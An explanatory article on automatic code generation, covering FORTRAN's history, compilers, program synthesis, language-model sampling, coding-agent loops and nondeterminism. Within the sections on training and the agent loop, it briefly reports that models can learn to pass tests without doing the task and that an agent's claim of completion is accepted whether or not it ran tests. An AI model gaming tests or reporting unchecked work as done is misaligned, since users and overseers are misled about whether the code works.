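# Automatic code generation and the verification of machine-written code

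## What is automatic code generation, and what does it leave for people to do?

In automatic code generation, one computer program writes another. The practice is nearly as old as the computer, and almost all software depends on it. A processor executes only machine code, a series of numbers that each stand for a small operation such as fetching a value from memory or adding two values. Machine code is slow for people to write and very hard to read, so they write source code in a programming language such as FORTRAN, C or Python. A program called a compiler then translates the source code into machine code and should preserve its meaning. Almost every programmer checks only the source code, not the machine code that runs, and so relies on the compiler to translate it correctly.

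A generator is any program that outputs another program, and a compiler is one kind. Generators start from a specification, which states what the program must do in ordinary language, examples, a model or logic. Some work from an engineer's diagram of a control system, others from a few sample inputs and outputs. Language models are a more recent kind of generator, and people can give them instructions in English. A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and revises the code in a loop. Someone who asks a coding agent for a program usually uses two generators, since the agent turns the request into source code and a compiler turns the source code into machine code.

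### From paper tape to FORTRAN

Automatic code generation used to be called automatic programming, a term whose meaning has changed several times. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) says the oldest paper he knows on the subject dates from the 1940s, when Saul Gorn of the Aberdeen Proving Ground asked whether automatic programming was feasible. Programmers then entered programs on paper tape and punched the holes themselves. Gorn proposed that they write a short code such as CLA and let the machine punch the holes. Programmers now call such a tool an assembler and no longer think of it as automating their job.

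By 1954 the term "automatic programming" had broadened, as John Backus, who led the FORTRAN project at IBM, recalled in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981). Some people still used it to mean readable names for operations and memory addresses, while others meant fetching ready-made routines from a library. Most of the larger systems simulated a more convenient computer on top of the real one. The simulated computer had floating-point arithmetic (arithmetic on numbers of widely varying size, including fractions) and index registers (hardware counters for stepping through lists), which the machines of the day lacked.

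These systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. Programmers who had used them, and who had struggled with the same problems by hand, concluded that no machine could write efficient programs. Backus also attributed the disbelief to enthusiasts who had advertised systems with an almost human ability to understand what the user needed. Anyone who looked closely found that the systems did clerical tasks clumsily and with many exceptions.

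IBM's next large machine, the 704, made the efficiency problem worse. On earlier computers, floating-point routines took up so much of the running time that clumsy code elsewhere was hardly noticeable. The 704 did floating-point arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, so inefficiency in the rest of a program became obvious. Backus and his colleagues believed that users might well reject FORTRAN if its output ran only half as fast as hand-written code. They therefore treated designing the language as the easy part and put their effort into the translator. The project was worth trying because programming was so expensive. A computer centre's programmers cost at least as much as its computer, and debugging took up a quarter to a half of the machine's time, so programming and debugging could account for three-quarters of the cost of running the centre.

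The FORTRAN group predicted in its preliminary report of 1954 that FORTRAN would "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", a phrase that Backus quoted in 1981 with an added exclamation mark. The group made no provision in the report for locating errors in formulas. It suggested that programmers check their work by reconstructing the specification of the problem from the FORTRAN text, independently of the original. The group expected to finish the compiler in about six months, and gave the same estimate whenever anyone asked until the compiler went out to customers in April 1957.

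### One program in 1957

When Backus, Beeber and colleagues presented *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* at a conference in Los Angeles in February 1957, they described the goal in words that would fit a product launch today: the programmer would specify a numerical procedure in a concise, mathematical language, and the machine would obtain an efficient program "from this specification". Their first example was a formula for a root of a quadratic equation, which takes a single FORTRAN statement:

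`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

B/2.0 appears twice in the formula, but the compiled program computes it once. The formula also includes a square, which the compiled program computes with one multiplication instead of calling the slower general routine for powers. The programmer didn't ask for these optimizations and can ignore them because neither changes the intended result.

The paper also describes a programmer who took a one-day course on FORTRAN and spent some more time with the manual. He then wrote a 47-statement program in four hours, and the 704 compiled it in six minutes into about 1,000 instructions. The program's first output was wrong. By studying the output alone, he traced the fault to a FORTRAN statement he had written. He rewrote the statement, recompiled, and found the program correct. He estimated that coding it by hand might have taken three days, plus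 an unknown time for debugging, and that the result would not have run appreciably faster. Backus and colleagues do not explain how he knew that the second output was right.

They warned that a single case, picked by the people who built the system, seldom measures its usefulness well. Backus gave better figures the following year in *Automatic Programming*. The Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract, had kept careful records of many jobs written in FORTRAN and in symbolic machine language. A debugged instruction cost it about a quarter as much when FORTRAN produced it as when it came from a program in symbolic machine language. Users found that the compiled programs ran at about the speed of hand-written ones. Some sixty sites had 704s equipped for FORTRAN, and the compiler was reportedly producing more than half of the instructions for those machines. Backus was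 still judging his own work, and most sites could not supply accurate costs, but such wide use is evidence against the doubts of 1954. The 1957 job does seem to have been unusually favorable to FORTRAN. It yielded about 21 instructions per statement, compared with an average of seven a year later, although the earlier count may include library routines that the average leaves out.

Errors now came from the compiler as well as from the people using it. Until late in the summer of 1957, its developers were busy tracking down bugs that customers reported by telegram, letter and telephone. Backus remembered how the first fragments of compiled code had astonished them: jumps matched no statement in the source, expressions were rearranged past recognition, and the same statement produced no instructions in one place and many in another. Whoever had written the relevant part of the compiler could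 usually work out what had happened, but a customer had little hope of doing so and, as long as the answers came out right, little reason to try.

### Parnas's argument

In 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist with long experience of military software, resigned from a panel that advised the United States government on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles. He submitted eight short essays on why its software would never be trustworthy. One of them, on automatic programming, answered a claim he had heard throughout his career, that people need only write the specification and the computer will find the program.

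Parnas began with the history of automatic programming. Gorn's programmer wrote CLA and the machine punched the tape, while the FORTRAN programmer wrote a formula and the machine produced the instructions. Each time, a person stated what he wanted in a notation further from the hardware than the last one, and a program filled in the rest. Parnas concluded that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language than was then available". It was feasible, since people had been doing it for decades, but it was still unclear whether the resulting programs would be efficient and whether they would be more reliable.

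Parnas's answer depends on what the specification contains. If it describes an algorithm, a procedure for getting the result, then whoever writes it is writing a program, and little has changed. Better languages had made software more reliable by sparing programmers some detail, but he thought the existing ones were already decent and didn't expect another improvement that large.

Suppose instead that the specification gives only the properties of the result. For example, "The output contains the same names as the input, in alphabetical order" does not give a method of sorting. A generator then has to search for a program that meets the specification, which is the task of program synthesis. Parnas expected such programs to be "woefully inefficient", and useless for systems with limited computing power and hard deadlines. He also considered the effect on reliability "not yet clear", because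 experience had shown that people make mistakes in such specifications just as they do in algorithms. For missile defence, nobody had the information to write a trustworthy specification, so even a perfect generator would not help.

The argument's claim about efficiency was a forecast, like those FORTRAN's doubters had made in 1954, and such a forecast can fail when somebody builds a better generator. Its claim about mistakes does not depend on the generator. For example, the compiler translated the 1957 programmer's faulty statement with the fault intact. But "euphemism" understates what a higher-level language can do. Charles Rich and Richard Waters, who built programming tools at MIT, judged in *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992) that FORTRAN was arguably a greater step than anything since, because it let large numbers of scientists use a computer without hiring a programmer.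 The scientists still had to program, but FORTRAN left them much less of that work to do.

### A prompt in English

On Parnas's account, a prompt to a coding agent would be a program in another high-level language. But English, unlike a programming language, has no rules that fix what each statement means.

Rich and Waters showed how much this matters with a small example. They described in two English sentences a function that reads a string of characters. If the string contains an octal number (a number in base eight), with or without blanks around it, the function returns the number's value; otherwise it returns -1. They did not specify whether the number may have a minus sign, or what should happen if it is too large for the computer to represent. Their own version in Pascal accepts no sign, because -1 could otherwise mean either "minus one" or "not a number". It lets oversized numbers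 overflow, so it can return a wrong value. Another programmer could accept the minus sign and still claim to have followed the description. Given the string "-7", that program would return -7, while theirs would return -1.

Adding detail to a requirement helps, but Rich and Waters doubted that it could ever make the requirement complete. For example, a description of a cash machine might say that the customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and an amount, and receives the money. That leaves out what the screens look like, what the machine compares the password with, how the bank protects its list of passwords from its own staff, how fast the machine must respond, and what it should do about every possible failure of the card, the telephone line or the central computer. Rich and Waters saw no practical limit to such a list. People can work from incomplete requirements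 because whoever does the job makes a good-faith effort to fill in what was left out. An automatic system would have to do the same, and also explain which assumptions it had added so that users could "debug those assumptions".

A prompt usually fits neither of Parnas's two cases, because it rarely sets out an algorithm or fully specifies the properties of the result. A fault can then enter even though the person wrote nothing false and the generator contradicted nothing in the prompt, because the person left something out and the generator filled the gap with something the person would not have chosen. The FORTRAN compiler also made many choices, but only about how to reach a result that the source code had already determined, whereas a coding agent also determines part of the result.

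The Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra thought it was a mistake to instruct machines in ordinary language. He argued in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* that the few simple rules a formal text has to obey exclude all sorts of nonsense that people can hardly avoid in their native tongues. He thought the naturalness of ordinary language was the ease with which people can use it to make statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious". He also suspected that machines that took instructions in English or Dutch would be as difficult to make as to use. Engineers have since made them, but they may still be difficult to use well because nonsense in the instructions can go undetected.

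Gabriella Gonzalez's *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026) tests the older arguments in practice. OpenAI had published Symphony, a program that hands out tasks to coding agents, along with a long specification, and invited readers to have an agent build Symphony from that document in any language. Gonzalez found that much of the document was effectively code. It lists database fields one by one and includes pseudocode. It also gives a formula for how long Symphony waits after a failure, starting at ten seconds and doubling with each further failure, up to a default limit of five minutes. This is Parnas's first case, in which writing the specification is programming. Even with this much detail, when Gonzalez asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to build Symphony in the language Haskell, the result had several bugs. After the error messages stopped, the system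 still made no progress on a sample task, which was to create an empty repository (a store for a project's files).

That was a single attempt, made in March 2026 with one agent and a less common language, so it cannot show how often such attempts fail. Gonzalez's own figures can also be read two ways. The specification was about a sixth of the size of OpenAI's implementation, so even this code-like document left a good deal for the generator to fill in. If agents came to do this reliably, they would save programmers real work, as FORTRAN did. Some experienced programmers think that this has begun to happen. Conffab's *Reports of code's death are greatly exaggerated* (2026) is by a software engineer of several decades who had seen many schemes promoted as ways to get rid of programmers, and who would largely have agreed that a precise enough specification is simply code "until probably late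 2025". One engineer's change of mind is weaker evidence than a measurement, though this engineer had good reason to be sceptical.

People have also started to hand over the specification to machines. A computational biology group describes its routine in Fred Hutch's *Spec-Driven Development with spec-kit* (2026). Before coding starts, the project gets a document that sets out what users would want to do and lists acceptable behaviour in detail. Writing this by hand would be "extremely tedious" for projects with so few users, so the group has agents do the hard work. This is reasonable, but a machine may then have made some of the choices in the document that was supposed to constrain it, and someone still has to notice the wrong ones.

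How much detail to specify depends partly on the effort involved. Stack Overflow's *The right amount of spec for agentic development* (2026) suggests that most work with agents takes the least effort with a moderately detailed specification, which has enough structure and examples to make the intention concrete and enough automatic checks that reviewers do not have to guess. Developers who stop there choose to leave some decisions to the machine. Trust in the resulting code could then rest on five things: the generator that produced it, the tests it passes, a proof that it is correct, the specification behind it, and human review.

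## How do programs write other programs?

Programs write other programs in three main ways, each of which gives a different reason to expect the result to be correct. Compilers and tools that turn engineers' diagrams into code use fixed rules to translate an input that already states what to compute. Program synthesizers search through possible programs until they find one that meets the specification. Language models predict a program one small piece at a time, using patterns from the text and code in their training data.

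### From source code to bytes

To translate a C function that returns `x * 4 + 1` for a whole number x, the compiler first groups the characters of the expression into tokens: the name x, the multiplication sign, the number 4, the plus sign and the number 1. Its parser then arranges the tokens in a tree, following the grammar of C. Because multiplication comes before addition, the addition sits at the top of the tree, with the product of x and 4 on one side and the 1 on the other. If x is 3, the result is 13. Putting the multiplication at the top would produce 15, but the grammar doesn't allow that tree. If the text doesn't fit the grammar, the compiler reports an error instead of translating it.

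From the tree, the compiler produces an intermediate form, a simple language that belongs neither to the programmer nor to any particular processor. A common kind allows one operation per line:

```
t1 = x * 4
t2 = t1 + 1
return t2
```

Most optimization happens here. The compiler has many rewriting rules, each with conditions under which the new code gives the same result as the old. One rule replaces multiplication by a power of two with a shift, which moves a number's binary digits to the left, much as writing a zero after a decimal number multiplies it by ten. This rule turns the first line into a shift by two places. Other rules calculate constant expressions in advance, delete results that nothing uses, or compute a repeated expression only once, as the FORTRAN compiler did with B/2.0 in 1957. Compilers go over the code many times because one rewrite often makes another possible.

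The last stages choose machine instructions, put them in order and assign values to registers, the few storage places inside the processor. A 64-bit x86 processor, the kind in most desktop computers, has sixteen general-purpose registers, but a long function may have hundreds of intermediate values. Two values can share a register only if the program never needs both at once. When the registers run out, the compiler keeps some values in memory, which is slower.

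The example is too small for that problem, and the x86 has an instruction that suits it. The instruction, `lea`, exists to compute memory addresses, so it can multiply a register by four and add a constant in one step. On Linux, x arrives in the register rdi and the result leaves in eax, and the whole expression becomes

`lea eax, [rdi*4+1]`

In machine code, that is the seven bytes `8D 04 BD 01 00 00 00`. A single instruction, designed to compute memory addresses, does both the multiplication and the addition. Such changes astonished Backus's team when they first read their compiler's output.

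A reader can trace each step a compiler takes back to a rule and check each rule separately. The C standard also defines what the source code means, so the reader can check the machine code against that meaning. Whenever C defines a result for a program, a correct compiler produces machine code that gives that result.

C does not define the result of every calculation. If x is greater than 536,870,911, then x times four is too large for the usual 32-bit integer, and the definition of C places no requirement on what the program does next. Compilers use this freedom to simplify code. With optimization switched on, the widely used compiler GCC replaces the comparison `x + 1 > x` with "true", because it holds for every x whose sum fits. If a programmer wrote that comparison to detect numbers that are too large, the check is gone, even though the compiler followed the rules of C.

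### From control diagrams to C

Many control programs in cars and aircraft begin as diagrams. An engineer draws blocks that stand for operations such as subtracting, multiplying by a constant or adding up a value over time, and connects them with wires that carry numbers. Simulink, from MathWorks, can run such a diagram on a desktop computer together with a model of the car, and an add-on called Embedded Coder turns the diagram into C. SCADE, from Ansys, does a similar job under stricter rules, and Airbus has used it for flight-control software.

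In a diagram of a simple cruise control, one block subtracts the car's speed from the target speed to get the error. One branch multiplies the error by a constant, and another adds up the error over time and multiplies the total by a second constant. The sum of both results sets the throttle, which a final block keeps between 0 (closed) and 1 (fully open).

To generate code, the tool first puts the blocks in order, since a block can run only after the blocks that feed it. If the wires form a loop in which a value depends on itself at the same instant, no such order exists, and the engineer has to put a delay into the loop. The tool then gives each wire a variable, writes a few lines of C for each block, and wraps them in a function that the car's software calls at a fixed interval. With an interval of a hundredth of a second, the core of that function might look like this:

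```
error = target - speed;
total = total + 0.01 * error;
throttle = 0.1 * error + 0.02 * total;
if (throttle > 1.0) throttle = 1.0;
if (throttle < 0.0) throttle = 0.0;
```

An ordinary C compiler turns this into machine code, so the cruise control passes through two generators on its way to the car.

SCADE's language descends from Lustre, which researchers in Grenoble designed in the 1980s for systems that respond to their surroundings at regular intervals. The SCADE language has a formal definition that gives each diagram exactly one meaning. The C that SCADE generates has no unbounded loops and allocates no extra memory while it runs, so engineers can work out beforehand the most time and memory each step could need. Simulink offers a much wider range of blocks, and its users have mostly relied on the simulator's behavior to define what a diagram means. Aviation authorities accept less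 checking of either tool's generated code only after tool qualification, which requires someone to supply enough evidence about the tool.

The cruise control above has a design error in its diagram, which even a perfect tool would have reproduced in the C. Suppose the car climbs a hill so steep that it stays 5 metres per second below its target for a minute. The total, if it started at zero, reaches 300. On the way down the car runs 5 metres per second too fast, but the total falls by only 5 each second, and the code holds the throttle fully open for another 45 seconds. Control engineers call this fault windup and usually fix it by freezing the total while the throttle is at its limit. The advantage of the diagram is that the engineer can simulate the hill before the car is built.

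### Searching for a program

The cruise-control diagram specifies how to compute the throttle, but a program synthesizer gets no such instructions. *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (Alur, Bodik and colleagues) shows how a synthesizer can find a function that returns the larger of two whole numbers, x and y. The specification requires the result to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of the two. The user also supplies a grammar listing the pieces a solution may contain, which here are x, y, 0, 1, addition, subtraction, comparison and if-then-else.

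Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis has been a popular method for writing programs automatically. In it, two programs take turns. A learner proposes a candidate that is correct on every example collected so far. A verifier then looks for an input on which the candidate breaks the specification. If it finds one, that input is added to the examples and the learner proposes a new candidate. If no such input exists, the candidate is the answer. The verifier is usually an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values make a logical formula true, including formulas about numbers.

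The learner in this run tried short expressions before long ones:

| Candidate | Counterexample (x, y) | Candidate's result | Right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| y | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none | | |

The learner guessed the constant 1 because after two rounds it had only two examples, and the right result for both was 1. Likewise, x + y is right on the first three examples, so someone who had tested it only on those inputs would have accepted it.

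The last candidate is equivalent to "if x is at least y then x else y". Testing inputs one by one could never confirm that it is correct, because there are infinitely many pairs of whole numbers, so the solver splits them into two cases. Where x ≤ y, the expression returns y, which is at least x by assumption and trivially meets the other two conditions. Where x > y, it returns x, and the same argument applies with the names exchanged. No pair can violate the specification, so the verifier accepts the program.

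Learners cannot search this way for long programs, because the number of possible programs grows exponentially with length. If each line could be any of ten instructions, there would be 100 two-line programs, 1,000 three-line programs and 10^20 twenty-line programs. A computer that checked a billion programs a second would need more than 3,000 years to check the twenty-line programs, and a real language offers far more than ten choices per line. Even the small grammar for the maximum allows 768 different whole-number expressions with six parts, the number of parts in the correct answer.

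The examples reduce this number. When two expressions give the same results on every example so far, the learner needs to keep only one of them to build longer expressions. After the first two counterexamples, for instance, 1 and x + y are interchangeable because both give 1. They give different results on the third, which is why the learner restarts its enumeration whenever a new example arrives. In the run above, it enumerated about 200 expressions, stored about 80 and sent only five to the solver.

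Such savings only postpone the problem. Alur and colleagues compared this enumeration with two other kinds of search. One used a solver to find candidates as well as check them. The other, like evolutionary search, changed candidates and scored the results; it made the changes at random and favoured versions that failed on fewer examples. Enumeration did best on nearly all the problems, but none of the three prototypes could, within five minutes, synthesize a loop-free function that finds an item's place in a sorted list of more than four items. Sketch, an older and more carefully tuned system, succeeded with seven. The exact limits are out of date, since these were early prototypes tested on a small set of problems, but the exponential growth that causes such limits remains.

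Restricting the grammar makes the search smaller, but it can also exclude every correct program. *Proving Unrealizability for Syntax-Guided Synthesis* (2019) removes if-then-else from a grammar for the maximum of x and y, leaving only x, y, 0, 1 and addition. Four inputs are enough to show that no solution exists. Every expression in that grammar has the form ax + by + c, for some whole numbers a, b and c. The input (0, 0) forces c to be 0, (0, 1) forces b to be 1, and (1, 0) forces a to be 1. The expression therefore gives 2 on (1, 1), where the maximum is 1. A synthesizer that can carry out such a proof can report that no solution exists, while a simpler one would keep searching forever.

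A solver-based synthesizer gives a strong guarantee about any program it returns. *On Counterexample Guided Quantifier Instantiation for Synthesis in CVC4* (2015), which builds synthesis into the SMT solver CVC4, describes its method as "solution-sound", meaning that every program the method returns is a solution. If the solver itself is correct, the program meets the specification on every input the specification covers. However, the method may fail to find a program, and the specification may not describe what the user wanted.

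The specification may permit several quite different programs, in which case the search order determines which one is returned. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) notes that counterexample-guided synthesis tries candidates of increasing size and so tends to return the simplest. This sometimes happens to favor the intended program. For example, without the condition that the result must equal x or y, the maximum plus a million would also satisfy the specification, but the search would reach the plain maximum first because it is shorter.

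### Examples and reference programs

Such preferences matter much more when the specification consists of examples. FlashFill, a feature of Microsoft Excel, offers to complete a column that a user has started to fill in. If the user types "Lovelace" next to "Ada Lovelace", the intended program could be "take the second word", "take the last word", "take everything after the first space" or even "take characters 5 to 12". For "John von Neumann", the first three give "von", "Neumann" and "von Neumann". FlashFill ranks the programs that fit and applies the top one, and the user can correct a wrong guess by supplying another example. Alur, Singh and colleagues, in *Search-based Program Synthesis*, describe the underlying task as finding a program that agrees with all the user's examples and fits a syntactic template. This guarantees only that the program agrees with the examples, so somebody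 has to check the rest of the column.

A specification can also be another program. In superoptimization, the user supplies code that already works, and the synthesizer searches for a shorter or faster equivalent. Seshia, in *Formal Inductive Synthesis*, returns to the maximum of two numbers, this time as 32-bit integers and with no conditional statements allowed. His solution takes four lines:

```
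t1 = x ^ y;
t2 = -(x < y);
t3 = t1 & t2;
return t3 ^ x;
```

The symbol `^` compares two numbers digit by digit in binary and marks where they differ. In C, `x < y` is 1 if true and 0 if false, so t2 is either -1, which is all ones in binary, or 0. When x is smaller, t3 keeps all the differences between x and y, and applying them to x produces y. Otherwise t3 is 0 and the result is x. Avoiding a conditional can save time because processors predict which way a branch will go and lose time when the prediction is wrong. Few programmers would think to write this version, and few reviewers would immediately recognize it as a maximum, but a solver can show that it matches the ordinary version for every pair of inputs.

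Superoptimization overlaps with what a compiler does. Slides from a University of Washington course use the expression `reg6 * 4 + 1`, where reg6 is a register. Their grammar includes `s4addl`, a machine instruction that multiplies one value by four and adds another. A search of this grammar can find the single instruction `s4addl(reg6, 1)`, which resembles the `lea` in the earlier example. The compiler produced `lea` because its developers had written a rule for that pattern. A superoptimizer can find such shortcuts without a rule, but it takes far longer and works only on short pieces of code.

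### Predicting code token by token

Language models can write much longer programs than synthesizers can, and from much vaguer specifications. A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are common chunks such as a short word, part of a longer word or a few punctuation marks. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Software converts the prompt into a series of whole numbers, one for each token. The model then produces more tokens, and software turns those back into text.

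To produce a token, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

`p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / (exp(s(1)/T) + exp(s(2)/T) + ...)`

Here s(i) is the score of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

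Suppose a model is writing the maximum function in Python and has produced `return x if x`. Suppose also that only three tokens could come next: `>=` with a score of 2, `>` with 1 and `<` with 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5, `>=` rises to 87% and `<` falls below 2%. At temperature 0, by convention, the software always takes the token with the highest score. Both `>=` and `>` lead naturally to a correct function. But after `<`, the likely ending `y else y` gives the minimum, and nothing in the sampling step rules it out.

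A model first learns to predict the next token in huge amounts of existing text and code, including code with mistakes. Developers then commonly train it further on the results of running its own programs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one such method, reinforcement learning from execution feedback. The training system picks a programming problem that comes with tests and has the model attempt it. It runs the tests in a sealed-off environment and gives the attempt a reward equal to the fraction of tests it passes. It then adjusts the model to make successful attempts more probable, and repeats the process thousands of times with new problems.

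A common way of making the adjustment, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same problem. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of such training, explains that measuring rewards against the group reduces the need for a second model to estimate how good an attempt is. If four attempts pass all, half, half and none of the tests, their rewards are 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Subtracting the average of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation, about 0.35, gives roughly 1.4, 0, 0 and -1.4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the first attempt and lowers it for those in the last. If all four had earned the same reward, every figure would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem. *CodeMidas* (2026), a system for producing training problems from existing code, avoids this by keeping only problems with both successful and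 failed attempts.

The training makes the model more likely to write code that passes tests, and sometimes code that passes them without doing the task. It does not check the programs the model writes later, so any checking of those must come from the user or the agent's own loop.

### The coding agent's loop

A coding agent consists of a language model and an ordinary program that runs it, often called a harness. According to Bolin, Codex's harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools, the agent's permissions, the current folder and, at the end, the user's request. If the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, the model may first produce a tool call, a piece of structured text that requests the command `cat README.md`. The harness runs the command, adds the file's contents to the prompt and runs the model again. The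 next tool call might edit the file or run a test, and the harness adds that result too. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call.

The harness sends the model the whole conversation with every call, because the model keeps no memory between calls. A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and every model has a limit on how many tokens it can handle at once, so Codex replaces the conversation with a shorter version when it grows past a set length. An agent on a long task may therefore be working partly from a condensed record of the user's instructions and its own earlier steps.

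The loop resembles counterexample-guided synthesis. In both, when a candidate fails, the failure goes back to the generator, which produces a new one. But the synthesizer stops when its verifier has shown that no counterexample exists, while Codex stops when the model writes something like "I added the architecture.md you asked for". The loop accepts this message whether the model has run a thorough set of tests, a single test, or none. Many users and companies add stricter checks around the agent, and any guarantee then comes from those checks.

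### Why the same prompt gives different programs

Random sampling is the most obvious reason that a model can write different programs for the same problem. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent each of 829 programming problems to ChatGPT five times at its default temperature of 1, and ran the five programs on the same tests. For 76%, 51% and 48% of the problems in the three collections they used, no test produced the same output from all five programs. For about 40% of the problems in HumanEval, a popular collection of short problems, one of the five programs passed every test and another passed none.

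Those models are several generations old, and newer ones can be more consistent. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) had GPT-5 write test cases for 43 requirements three times, and the success rate was close to 96% each time, even though OpenAI does not let users set that model's temperature. Writing test cases is a narrower task than writing whole programs, though, and small differences have more time to grow on long tasks.

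Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much coding agents' results vary between runs. They ran six combinations of model and harness ten times on each of 500 tasks at each of two temperature settings, for a total of 60,000 runs. The tasks came from SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects. Repeated runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. One agent solved 34.4% of the tasks on an average run, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% in all five. The strongest agent was more consistent, solving 63.5% on an average run, 76.2% at least once in five attempts, and 49.1% in all five. All the models had publicly downloadable weights, and leading commercial agents may vary less.

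Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores still varied about as much from run to run at temperature 0, even though that setting leaves nothing to chance in the choice of token. One agent also solved only 20.4% of the tasks at temperature 0, compared with 31.4% at temperature 1, so users who want repeatable output may have to accept lower quality.

The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers round the results of floating-point operations, so the order of additions can change a sum. In an extreme example from Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A company that serves a model to many users processes their requests in batches. The batch size depends on how busy the server is and can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers,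 so other people's requests can affect a user's output. Usually the effect is far too small to matter, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can reverse their ranking.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, asked a large open model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then his birthplace appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight. After the company rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

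That experiment used prose, and in code the differences are sometimes harmless. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Anthropic's model Haiku 4.5 produced six versions of one program in 50 runs at temperature 0, and the versions differed only in things like variable names, spacing and the wording of comments.

### Repeatable and correct are different things

The software consultant Martin Fowler sees the variation as a break with earlier programming tools. In a passage quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, he writes that he could compile a FORTRAN function a hundred times and get "the exact same bugs", but he can't store a prompt and expect the same behaviour later. This makes it harder to reproduce a fault or rebuild an old version. Programmers usually deal with this by storing the generated code as well as the prompt, which they never needed to do with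 machine code.

But repeatable output can still be wrong. With the arithmetic fixed and the temperature at 0, a model that writes the minimum instead of the maximum will repeat that mistake every time. A new version of a compiler, on the other hand, may turn the same source code into quite different machine code, but programmers rarely care because both versions of the compiler have to preserve the source code's meaning. The blogger alpaylan, in *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers*, likewise sees the gaps in a prompt as a bigger change than the variation in the output.

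A compiler's developers can write down the rule that turns `x * 4` into a shift, state when it applies and prove that it preserves the result. A language model is also a fixed calculation after training, but its billions of numbers contain no separate rule for "the larger of two values" that someone could look up and check. There is also no definition of English that would settle whether the output means the same as the prompt. A C compiler discards comments and extra spaces before translating, but a language model's results can change with the prompt's format even when its meaning stays the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which format changes alone produced a median spread of 7.5 percentage points in accuracy across the tasks tested.

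The table compares the three methods as people normally use them.

| Method | Input | Determinism | Who fills the gaps in the specification | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (compilers, Embedded Coder, SCADE) | Source code or a control diagram | Normally the same output for the same input, tool version and settings | The person who writes the code or draws the diagram; the tool only where the language leaves a choice | A mistake in the source or diagram reaches the machine code intact |
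| Program synthesis | A logical formula, examples or a reference program, usually with a grammar | Depends on the search; some methods make random choices | The search order or ranking, which often favours short programs | The search runs out of time, or finds a program that fits the specification but not the user's intention |
| Language models and coding agents | A request in ordinary language, existing code and the output of tools | Output can vary, even at temperature 0 | The model, from patterns in its training data and whatever is in the prompt | Plausible code that does something else, or that passes the available tests and fails on other inputs |

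## How is generated code used to manage computing resources?

Resource-managing code divides a computer's limited processor time, memory and network capacity among the programs that need them. An operating system's scheduler selects the task that runs next on each processor core. A cache holds copies of data that programs use often, and its eviction policy determines which item to drop when the cache is full. In a data centre, a cluster manager assigns jobs across thousands of machines. Language models now write some of this code, and Google has run one such program across its data centres since at least the spring of 2024.

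Finding the best possible decision usually takes too long, so engineers write heuristics, which are rules that work well most of the time. Different workloads suit different heuristics. In *VULCAN*, Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues (2027) ran 17 cache eviction policies on recordings of storage traffic from 106 customers, and no policy was best for even half of the customers. Few companies could pay engineers to write a separate policy for every customer. In a later experiment, language models wrote a policy for each of 32 caches, at about $8.50 per policy.

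### How far one fault can spread

A fault in code that manages a computing resource affects every program that depends on the resource, including programs with no faults of their own. In October 2025 such a fault disrupted Amazon's cloud services in Northern Virginia for more than fourteen hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes act in a particular order. AWS does not attribute it to AI-written code, and programmers made this kind of mistake long before language models existed.

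DynamoDB is a database service on which many other AWS services depend. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's system for turning names into numerical addresses. The right addresses change all the time as AWS adds and replaces equipment, so AWS leaves the updates to automation. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan of where to send traffic, and three independent copies of a program called the Enactor put the plans into effect. An Enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. On the night of 19 October, this led to the following sequence:

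1. One Enactor checked its plan and started work, but unusual delays held it up.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the new plan with its old one. Its check was by then out of date.
4. The second Enactor cleaned up by deleting plans much older than its own, including the old plan that was now in force.
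5. Every address disappeared from DynamoDB's DNS record. With the active plan gone, none of the Enactors could apply another.

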